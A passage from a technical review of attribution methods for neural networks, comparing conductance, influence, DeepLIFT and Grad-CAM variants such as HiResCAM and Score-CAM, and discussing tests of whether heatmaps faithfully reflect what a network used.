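Conductance had the highest accuracy at every size. From five filters to twenty, its lead over gradient times activation shrank from 11.9 points to 3.4, while its lead over influence shrank only from 20.4 to 15.3. Influence did better than activation, which agrees with the expert experiment by Leino and colleagues.

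The tests were small. The percentages for the water vessels are consistent with 82 test photographs, so one photograph equals 1.2 percentage points. On that set, influence led conductance by one photograph with 15 filters. If the other sets were of similar size, the 3.4-point lead over gradient times activation is about eleven photographs in total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues repeated the test on a network that sorts questions into five types by the kind of answer they need, such as a date or a number. With five filters, accuracy on 566 test questions was 86.58 per cent for conductance, 80.58 for influence, 73.16 for gradient times activation and 54.17 for activation. With twenty filters, accuracy was between 91 and 94 per cent for all four measures, so the choice of measure mattered mainly when the classifier had very few filters.

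Feature selection avoids the artefact caused by removing filters one at a time, but it tests a new classifier instead of the original network. A filter can help the new classifier recognise meerkats even if the original network hardly used it to do so.

### The sentiment network

The text classifier in the 2018 paper rates reviews as positive or negative. It represents each word by an embedding of 50 numbers, which are all zero in the baseline. A convolutional layer applies 256 filters to windows of three to six words. Each filter passes on only its largest activation in the sentence, and two small layers turn these 256 numbers into a score. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the filters one at a time for 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews.

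Internal influence had a correlation of −0.43 with the drop in the score, so removing filters with more influence tended to lower the score less, or even raise it. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the two factors in the conductance formula that influence omits, which are the change in each input and the effect of that input on the filter. With a baseline of zero, the change in the input is the embedding itself, and most of the numbers in these embeddings were negative.

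With a constant gradient, influence and conductance differ in sign only when the unit's activation is lower for the sentence than for the baseline, as it was for h<sub>3</sub> in the earlier three-unit network. Negative inputs do not necessarily lower the activation, because a filter that multiplies an input by −1 becomes more active as the input falls.

A ReLU activation cannot fall below zero, so in a ReLU network the explanation also requires filters that are already active at the baseline. The 2018 paper does not report how the activations changed, so the cause of the negative correlation is uncertain.

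Many more filters contributed to each prediction here than in the image classifier. Dhamdhere and colleagues recorded the sign of every filter's conductance on about 4,000 sentences, treating values within 0.01 of zero as zero. They found what they call a division of labour, in which almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both.

The network's structure may explain much of this pattern. The correlation of 0.99 for gradient times activation suggests that the layers after the filters behave almost linearly. If so, each filter has a nearly fixed weight, and its conductance keeps the same sign as long as its activation always moves in the same direction from the baseline.

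The researchers also looked for filters that handle negation. In the sentence "this is not good", three filters had high conductance that came mainly from the words "not good". Among the 4,000 sentences, these filters also had high conductance for phrases such as "if not memorable" and "nothing if not sincere", and for some sentences without negation. A different group responded to "not bad" and also to "never boring" and "never fails".

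The examples from Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that some filters detect common negated phrases, but they don't support the broader conclusion that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it. Each filter covers at least three words, so it could learn "not good" as a fixed pattern without a general way of reversing a word's meaning. The researchers could have tested this by removing the three filters and checking whether the network then classified "not good" as positive.

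### The dispute over completeness

Dhamdhere and colleagues objected that internal influence can have the wrong sign and that its scores do not add up to the change in the output. Their example of a wrong sign is a network with one hidden unit, h = −x, whose activation is also the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, but the unit's influence is +1.

Leino and colleagues replied that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, and that they saw no reason to require sensitivities to add up to a particular total. The constant unit described earlier, with an influence of 3 and a conductance of zero, would be a good one to adjust to raise the output.

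They also pointed out that game theorists do not always require completeness, even when dividing credit, citing Straffin's analysis of two measures of voting power, only one of which satisfies completeness. The right choice depends on how independent the voters are. With three voters and majority rule, a voter is decisive when the other two disagree. If the voters decide independently, each with an even chance of voting yes, this happens half the time, and the three voters' powers add up to 1.5. If they all have the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, it happens a third of the time, and the powers add up to 1. The second case resembles the path used for conductance, where all the inputs move away from the baseline together.

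In the 2019 version, Dhamdhere and colleagues made completeness one of three explicit axioms, along with linearity and a requirement that a unit with no effect on the output score zero. For functions on a bounded grid of whole numbers, they proved that any method satisfying all three must add up gradients along a path through the layer's possible activations, or average the results over several such paths. Internal influence satisfies every axiom except completeness. The theorem does not give someone interested in sensitivity a reason to require completeness.

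A fourth axiom, partition consistency, applies to networks whose inputs pass through separate groups of hidden units. It requires each group to receive the same total credit as the inputs that feed it. For example, let y<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>, y<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> and the output be √y<sub>1</sub> · y<sub>2</sub>, which equals x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> for positive inputs. For the change in inputs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x<sub>1</sub> a credit of one half, and conductance gives y<sub>1</sub> the same. Moving the hidden activations in a straight line instead gives y<sub>1</sub> only one third. (The paper prints two thirds because it omits a factor of ½.) Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that proving conductance unique would require another axiom.

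Completeness is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The paper recommends defining the practical task first, and notes that running the model many times can then work better. Its results concern input features, but conductance gets its completeness from Integrated Gradients.

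Leino and colleagues also pointed out that inputs along the Integrated Gradients path may not resemble real data. This affects text as well as photographs, since halving a word's embedding may give a vector that does not correspond to any word. Conductance uses the same path, so part of a unit's score may come from behaviour that real inputs never produce.

The experiments do not settle this point, because Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged influence over the same artificial inputs rather than over real photographs, as Leino and colleagues did for their experts.

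Dhamdhere and colleagues established that influence along the path is a poor guide to how much a filter contributed to a prediction. Leino and colleagues are right that this does not make influence a poor measure of sensitivity, but they presented no task on which it did better than conductance. They suspected that the two measures would have complementary uses and left the question to future work.

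Li and Janson (2024) criticise both measures in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*. They call gradient-based importance "inherently local", even when averaged over many inputs, and warn that it can misrepresent a component's overall importance in highly nonlinear models. "Local" describes a gradient at a single image better than it describes conductance, which uses gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input. But conductance follows only one path, and it does not measure the effect of removing a single component while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

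### How the baseline changes the scores

Conductance depends on the baseline even in a linear network. For example, a classifier for dark birds might have a single input, a brightness x that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its two hidden units compute darkness, d = 1 − x, and brightness, b = x, and the score for "dark bird" is 4d + b. For a photograph with x = 0.25, the score is 3.25.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Conductance of d | Conductance of b | Sum |
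|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, x = 0 | 4 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| The same grey, x = 0.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White, x = 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |

The darkness unit supplies 3 of the 3.25 points in the score, but its conductance is negative against a black baseline because the photograph is lighter than the baseline. Against a white baseline, its conductance is 3. Every row satisfies completeness, so checking the sum can't determine which baseline is appropriate. Averaging the black and white results gives 1 and −0.25, which hides the difference in sign.

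The influences are 4 and 1 for every baseline, because the gradients in this network are constant. In a nonlinear network, influence along the path can also depend on the baseline. Leino and colleagues can average over real inputs instead of choosing a baseline, but they then have to choose those inputs.

The objection about signs also depends on the baseline. In the network where h = −x, if the baseline is 2 instead of 0, the output rises from −2 to −1 as the input moves from 2 to 1. Conductance is then +1, the same as influence. Influence therefore has the wrong sign only when it is used to explain the change from the original baseline.

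In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) advise choosing a baseline by deciding what to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they use a black image, because the background is black. For DNA they use either the typical frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies.

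### DeepLIFT and the handwritten-digit test

The same 2017 paper introduced DeepLIFT, which, like conductance, explains the change from a baseline and satisfies completeness. At a nonlinear step, its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the saturated example, where y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), y rises by 2 and the output by 1. The ratio is ½, so y's attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as its conductance. DeepLIFT applies such rules in a single backward pass through the network.

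In July 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with conductance on a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10 per cent of units whose activations differed most from their values on a black image and reset them all to those values at once. They predicted the change in the output by adding up these units' attribution scores. The output was the top class's score minus the average score of all classes. They measured the error as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual changes.

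| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance predicted the effects of these joint removals no better than one gradient multiplied by each unit's change from the baseline, and using more integration steps did not help. This result is harder to dismiss than the one for single filters, because Shrikumar and colleagues removed many units together and reset them to the same baseline that conductance uses. Completeness did not help, because they reset only part of the layer.

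The tie with the simple gradient may mean that saturation had little effect in this small network. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against assuming that the same would hold elsewhere, and they advise against using the gradient alone in most cases because of saturation.

With its default settings, DeepLIFT had 8 per cent less error than conductance at 10 steps in the first layer and 43 per cent less in the second. It also ran far faster. The lower error came from a second rule, RevealCancel, which the default settings apply in fully connected layers. With the Rescale rule alone, DeepLIFT's errors were almost the same as conductance's.

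The function min(a, b), which a network can compute as a − ReLU(a − b), shows what RevealCancel adds. Suppose a and b are units that rise in proportion from 0 to 3 and 1, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Because b is always the smaller, conductance gives it all the credit. The Rescale rule does the same. But resetting either unit to zero would remove the whole output. RevealCancel treats the positive and negative inputs to the ReLU separately and averages over the two orders of adding them, which gives each unit half the credit.

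The test covers only one small network, and two of its three authors had also invented DeepLIFT. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate how DeepLIFT's scores depend on a network's implementation. In their example, the output is the product of two hidden units, each equal to 1 on the input and 0 at the baseline, and DeepLIFT gives each unit a score of one half. Replacing the second unit with two units that each compute its square root leaves the output unchanged for every input, but lowers DeepLIFT's score for the first unit to one third. The first unit's conductance stays at one half, and the two new units each have a conductance of one quarter.

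Researchers who use gradients to study language models have mostly chosen approximations other than conductance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls it "arguably the most principled" way to apply Integrated Gradients inside a network, but notes that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution do not use it.

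## Corrections to Grad-CAM, 2017 to 2021

Grad-CAM multiplies every position of a feature map by the same number, the map's average gradient. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers proposed replacements for this weight to make small objects show up in the heatmap, to match the effect of removing a filter, or to avoid gradients. HiResCAM (2020) dropped the averaging, and its heatmap is proven to show which positions contributed to the score, but only for networks that end in a single fully connected layer.

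Below, A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is still the activation of feature map k at row i and column j, and G<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation.

### Grad-CAM++ and small objects

An object that covers few positions appears faint in a Grad-CAM heatmap, because Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient over the whole grid. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a grid of 80 positions and three feature maps that respond to different parts of an image, at 15, 4 and 2 positions. Every active position has an activation and a gradient of 1. The weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region is less than a seventh as bright as the largest. Several dogs in one photograph can cause the same problem if they excite different filters.

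Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Chattopadhyay and Sarkar's team derive the coefficients from the second and third derivatives of the exponential of the class score. If the later layers contain only linear steps and ReLUs, the weight simplifies to

$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(G^k_{ij})}{2+G^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

apart from a factor that is the same for every map. In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, so the smallest region is now more than half as bright as the largest. The method still needs only one backward pass, because in such networks the higher derivatives are powers of the first.

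A drawback of Grad-CAM++ is that it discards negative gradients. For example, a filter that responds to dogs may have mostly negative gradients for "cat" and slightly positive ones in a few places. Grad-CAM gives this filter a negative weight, but Grad-CAM++ gives it a positive one, so the dog can appear in the heatmap for "cat".

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) asked five people which class a heatmap highlighted in each of 100 photographs containing two labelled classes. People could also answer "both" or "none". The researchers combined each heatmap with Guided Backpropagation. People named the right class about 71 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 31 per cent with Grad-CAM++.

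### XGrad-CAM and the class score

Fu and colleagues wanted weights that satisfy two axioms. Sensitivity requires a feature map's total in the heatmap to equal the fall in the class score when the map is set to zero. Conservation requires the whole heatmap to sum to the class score. They looked for weights that come as close as possible to both, and arrived at an average of the gradients in which each position counts in proportion to its activation:

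$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\,G^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}$$

They called the result XGrad-CAM. It relies on a property of ReLU networks that they proved. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the layers after the feature maps act as a linear function plus a constant that comes from their biases. The class score is therefore

$$S=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}+\text{bias terms}$$

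XGrad-CAM's heatmap always sums to the total of gradient times activation over all feature maps and positions, so its sum differs from the class score by exactly the bias terms. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16, this difference averaged 5.1 per cent of the score, compared with 30.3 per cent for Grad-CAM. XGrad-CAM's totals for individual feature maps were also closer to the effects of removing those maps, with an error of 8.5 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for Grad-CAM.

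The earlier example with two feature maps shows what this correction leaves unsolved. XGrad-CAM's weights there are 0.5 and −1, and the weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1-A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If a single linear layer without a bias follows the maps, the class score is 2, and these entries sum to 2. But the lower-right position, where the gradient of the first map is zero, is still as bright as the upper-left one. XGrad-CAM assigns each filter the right amount and then spreads it over the map in proportion to activation.

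### Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) replaces gradients with direct removal of feature maps. It sets one map at a time to zero, reruns the layers that follow, and bases the map's weight on the fall in the class score. Fu and colleagues divide this fall by the map's total activation, which makes Ablation-CAM satisfy sensitivity exactly. When a single linear layer follows the maps, this version gives the same weights as XGrad-CAM.

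VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps, so Ablation-CAM needs hundreds of partial runs. It took 0.735 seconds per image in Fu and colleagues' test, compared with 0.021 for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM. The extra time brought little improvement on VGG16, where XGrad-CAM's gradients already predicted most of the removal effects. Removing maps one at a time also has the weakness seen in the capped sum, because two maps both receive a weight of zero if either is enough for the full score.

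*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also avoids gradients, but does so by masking the image. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. This darkens everything except the regions where the filter was active. It then runs each masked image through the network, subtracts a baseline image's class score from the masked image's score, and turns the differences into weights with a softmax over the feature maps.

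Wang and colleagues motivated this correction with an example of three feature maps, to which Grad-CAM had assigned weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight covered an animal's head, but keeping only that region of the image raised the class score less than keeping only the region covered by either of the other maps. They call such cases "false confidence".

Score-CAM's main test, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, masked each image with its heatmap after blanking half the pixels. The network's confidence in the class fell by an average of 31.5 per cent with Score-CAM, compared with 47.8 for Grad-CAM and 45.5 for Grad-CAM++. The comparison favours Score-CAM because the test measures how much of the score remains after masking, and Score-CAM chooses its weights by nearly the same measurement. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no filter can count against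 the class. Score-CAM requires one full run of the network per feature map.

### Integrating along a path

Saturation can also bring Grad-CAM's gradients close to zero. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) averages heatmaps over a series of images that brighten from black to the photograph. For each image, it weights the feature maps by their gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but first subtracts from each activation its value on the black image.

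Integrated Grad-CAM resembles conductance but does not satisfy completeness. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the increase in activation during that step, whereas Integrated Grad-CAM multiplies it by the total increase since the baseline and averages the products. In the earlier saturated example, y has a conductance of 1, but Integrated Grad-CAM gives it 0.25, which is above zero but understates its contribution.

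The measured gains were small. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the share of the heatmap inside the labelled object rose from 55.44 to 55.94 per cent for VGG16 and from 60.08 to 60.41 per cent for ResNet-50. With 20 steps, each image took 54.8 milliseconds instead of 11.3. In ResNet-50, the class score is a linear function of the last convolutional layer, so its gradient is constant along the path and there is no saturation after that layer to correct. Any gain for ResNet-50 probably comes from the different activations of the darkened copies.

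### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the misplaced highlights to the averaging step. A single weight per map can only brighten, dim or invert the whole map, even when the gradients show that some positions count for the class and others against it. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

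$$H_{ij}=\sum_k G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

In the two-map example, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries sum to 2, which is the class score for a linear layer without a bias. The lower-right position, which Grad-CAM had marked as one of the two strongest, contributes nothing because the first map has a gradient of zero there and the second has an activation of zero.

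HiResCAM also solves the problem of small objects, without using higher derivatives. In the Grad-CAM++ example, the activation and gradient are both 1 at every active position, so HiResCAM makes all three regions equally bright.

**The proof.** Suppose that the last convolutional layer feeds one fully connected layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of all the activations plus a bias, with a separate weight for each filter at each position:

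$$s=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b$$

The gradient of s with respect to A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is w<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>. HiResCAM's value at a position is therefore the sum of w<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> over the maps, which is exactly the part of the score that comes from that position. Two facts follow:

$$\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}=s-b,\qquad s-s_{\,\text{position }(i,j)\text{ set to }0}=H_{ij}$$

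A positive value means the position raised the score, and a negative value means the position lowered it. Grad-CAM replaces each w<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> with the average weight for the whole map, a number the network never uses.

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to net contributions. If one filter adds 3 at a position and another subtracts 3, HiResCAM shows zero there, although the network used both. The guarantee also applies to positions in the last layer's grid, not to pixels.

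**Pooled networks.** Grad-CAM reduces to CAM on networks with global average pooling because each filter's gradient there is w<sub>k</sub>/Z at every position. HiResCAM does so for the same reason:

$$H_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{Z}A^k_{ij}=\frac1Z\,\mathrm{CAM}_{ij}$$

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in global average pooling followed by a single fully connected layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer of these networks. Fu and colleagues proved that XGrad-CAM and their version of Ablation-CAM also produce the same heatmaps there.

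Draelos and Carin state that HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16. It can also fail at earlier layers, where nonlinear steps follow. For example, a network can compute the capped sum min(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>). If z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are activations at two positions, both equal to 1, the ReLU's input is negative and both gradients are zero. The HiResCAM map is then blank, and the whole output of 1 counts as bias, although the output would be 0 if both activations were 0.

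The guarantee therefore goes beyond CAM's only for a narrow class of networks, those with one fully connected layer and no pooling. As a remedy for other networks, *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps, moving them in a straight line from zero to their final values, and produces one score per position. In the capped sum, each position gets a score of one half.

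In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) defend averaging gradients because individual gradients can change greatly after a small change in the activations. Averaging makes them more stable but loses detail. This concern does not apply to the networks in the proof, whose gradients are fixed weights, but it is a reason for caution at earlier layers. Their method keeps a gradient for each position and stabilizes it by averaging over enlarged copies of the image.

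### LayerCAM and earlier layers

*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also weights each position separately, but sets negative gradients to zero first. Separate weights suit early layers, where a single weight per feature map works badly. The method can therefore make heatmaps at several depths and merge them, taking rough locations from late layers and fine detail from earlier ones.

LayerCAM discards negative gradients, so its values do not sum to the class score. Where one filter adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 3, LayerCAM shows 3 instead of 0. Its outlines are sharper than Grad-CAM's, but it accounts for the score less exactly, even at the last convolutional layer of a network with a single fully connected layer.

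The table lists each method and the computation it requires. The last column gives the values for the two-map example before the final ReLU, in the order upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right.

| Method | Weight on A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> | Cost per image | Two-map example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | ΣG<sup>k</sup> / Z | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1, −1, 0, 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of ReLU(G<sup>k</sup>) | Same | 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4 |
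| XGrad-CAM | ΣA<sup>k</sup>G<sup>k</sup> / ΣA<sup>k</sup> | Same | 2, −2, 0, 2 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score without map k / ΣA<sup>k</sup> | 1 partial forward pass per map | 2, −2, 0, 2 |
| Score-CAM | Softmax of the scores of masked images | 1 forward pass per map | Depends on the image |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM's weight, at each step of a path | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | Depends on the path |
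| LayerCAM | ReLU(G<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>) | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per layer | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| HiResCAM | G<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 4, −2, 0, 0 |

### Filter scores and heatmaps from the same numbers

HiResCAM is gradient times activation, the measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues had used to rank filters, added up in a different direction. Writing out the products for the two-map example makes this visible:

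| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Map 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Heatmap | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Summing over positions gives each filter's score, and summing over filters gives HiResCAM's heatmap. Both sets of totals add up to 2. The table also shows which filter made a position bright.

Any measure that scores individual units can be made into a heatmap in the same way, by adding up the scores over the filters at each position. With conductance, the heatmap sums to the change in the output from the baseline, including in networks with several fully connected layers.

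### HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin needed networks on which the methods produce different heatmaps. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, and trained them on 7,087 photographs with labels for 20 classes. They tested the heatmaps on 1,449 other photographs in which people had outlined the objects.

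The first experiment measured the distance between each heatmap and the positions' true contributions to the class score. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof requires, because its formula is the same as the one for the true contributions. Grad-CAM's distance was never zero, and its class averages ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. The experiment's informative result is how much Grad-CAM's error varies between classes.

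Next, they turned each heatmap into an outline, using the threshold that worked best for each method, class and network, and measured its overlap with the human outline.

| Network | Grad-CAM, mean overlap | HiResCAM, mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Grad-CAM therefore found the objects slightly better, but its heatmaps reflected the score less accurately. Draelos and Carin suspected that averaging spreads the highlight beyond the positions that mattered, so that it covers more of the object. They showed online workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet and collected five answers to each question. For most classes, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, smoother and better focused on the object. For dogs, 71 per cent of answers called Grad-CAM's highlight larger and 14 per cent called HiResCAM's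 larger. For potted plants, the figures were 22 and 68 per cent.

In two examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap might reject a network for a fault it does not have.

### Why overlap cannot measure faithfulness

If a network recognises boats by the water around them, as in the earlier example, a faithful heatmap has no overlap with the boat, while a method that ignores the network and outlines the most prominent object has almost perfect overlap. Ranking the two by overlap therefore puts the unfaithful method first in the cases where someone would most want an explanation.

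On PASCAL VOC, HiResCAM scored lower on overlap even though it is exact for both networks, so the lower score cannot mean its explanations are worse. The same reasoning applies when people judge how well a heatmap fits an object. It also applies to the chest scans, where a heatmap that marks the lungs looks right but is not by itself evidence that the network used them.

Draelos and Carin are too strict in concluding that only a mathematical proof can establish faithfulness. Experiments can also provide a standard for judging it. For example, if a network is cut off from part of the image, any highlight there must be wrong. But the standard has to come from the network, so an outline drawn by a person can't serve as one.

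They suggest using overlap to judge the network instead of the explanation method, once the method is known to be exact. They read the low overlaps as a sign that their networks relied partly on backgrounds. Low overlap is not enough to show this, because overlap also falls when a network uses only part of an object or when the grid is too coarse to follow the object's outline.

### The family in 2026

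Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and found no weighting rule that is causally faithful, shows fine detail, takes little computation and works on any network. They recommend Grad-CAM-style methods as a first diagnostic tool because they are fast. Gradient-free methods often do better on tests of faithfulness or localisation, but newer methods do not consistently beat older ones, and the papers use different layers, thresholds and tests. The review does not include the HiResCAM or XGrad-CAM papers.

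Several recent methods need less computation than Score-CAM. ReciproCAM masks positions in the feature maps instead of the image, and its paper reports that it runs 148 times faster. Finer-CAM, another recent method, explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes rather than the score of one, much as Leino and colleagues did for "sports car" and "convertible" in 2018. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improves localisation on photographs of birds and cars.

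*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of redundant filters. It searches for a set of feature maps that preserves the predicted class, but would no longer do so if any single map were removed. In networks with several fully connected layers, the effect of one map can depend on the others, so the method tests combinations of maps. If either of two maps would be enough, it keeps only one, so a region can be blank in the heatmap even though it contains enough evidence for the prediction by itself.

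## Tests of whether Grad-CAM shows what the network used

Researchers test whether a heatmap is faithful by scrambling the network's weights, cutting the network off from part of the image, or deleting the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest. Overlap with an outline drawn by a person cannot show faithfulness, because the outline does not depend on the network. Grad-CAM's heatmaps change when the weights change. But in some networks they also highlight regions that cannot affect the prediction, and in one deletion study they did no better than a random ordering of the pixels.

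### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should at least change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

When the upper layers were randomized, Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so randomizing layers can change how bright each region is while leaving the outlines in place. This weakens the evidence from the two experiments with online workers in the original Grad-CAM paper, because the workers judged Guided Grad-CAM pictures.

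Passing the check proves only that a heatmap depends on the weights. Suppose a method reversed the ranking of positions in every Grad-CAM heatmap, putting the most important last. Scrambling the weights would change the reversed rankings exactly as much as the originals, so the method would pass even though its explanations would be the opposite of Grad-CAM's.

Failing the check is more informative, and some of Grad-CAM's successors come close to failing. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) ran it on 60 brain scans in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. In one version they randomised only the final classification layer, which makes the predictions meaningless but leaves every feature map unchanged. They measured the absolute rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps, averaged over five random draws.

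| Method | Correlation after scrambling the classification layer |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Eigen-CAM was certain to get this score because its heatmap is the same for every class. It displays the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and never uses the classification layer.

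LayerCAM uses gradients but discards the negative ones. With random weights, roughly half the gradients are positive, so LayerCAM adds up a roughly random half of the feature maps, and these sums probably look much alike. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM keep the signs, so new weights can turn a bright region dark. The figure for XGrad-CAM is weak evidence about the method in general, because the method's formula assumes that activations are never negative, and in this network they could be.

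On the same type of scan, the highest point of LayerCAM's heatmap fell inside the tumour in 30.7 per cent of cases, compared with 19.9 per cent for Grad-CAM. Someone choosing a method by that score would have picked LayerCAM, even though its heatmaps hardly depend on the classifier.

When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scrambled deeper layers as well, the scores for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM all fell to between 0.27 and 0.37, and they varied more between random draws than between methods. Unrelated heatmaps would also average above zero, because the measure ignores the sign of the correlation. The check can therefore show that a method doesn't depend on the classifier, but it can't rank the methods that do.

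Someone can also train a network to produce misleading heatmaps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned image classifiers so that Grad-CAM and similar methods gave false explanations while accuracy hardly changed. A reassuring heatmap is therefore weak evidence about a network whose builder has a motive to deceive.

### A network with no access to part of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed that Grad-CAM can mislead even when nobody has trained the network to produce misleading heatmaps. They built a classifier that could not use the bottom of the image and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted that region anyway.

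Grad-CAM can highlight positions that the network does not use, because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has two positions, one above the other, with activations of 1 and 3. The rest of the network uses only the upper position, with a weight of 1. The gradients are then 1 and 0, which Grad-CAM averages to give the whole map a weight of 0.5. The resulting heatmap is 0.5 at the top and 1.5 at the bottom, so it is brightest at the position that the network does not use. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

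**The theorem.** Taimeskhanov and colleagues first analysed a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that shrinks the grid from h by w to h′ by w′, and one linear layer that produces the class score. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. All its other weights, and all the values in the filters, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If h′ is even and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at row i and column j satisfies

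$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here m is the patch of the image that the filters cover at that position, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The right-hand side is positive for any patch that is not completely black, and it does not depend on which half of the image the patch is in. Grad-CAM is therefore expected to highlight bright patches that have no effect on the score.

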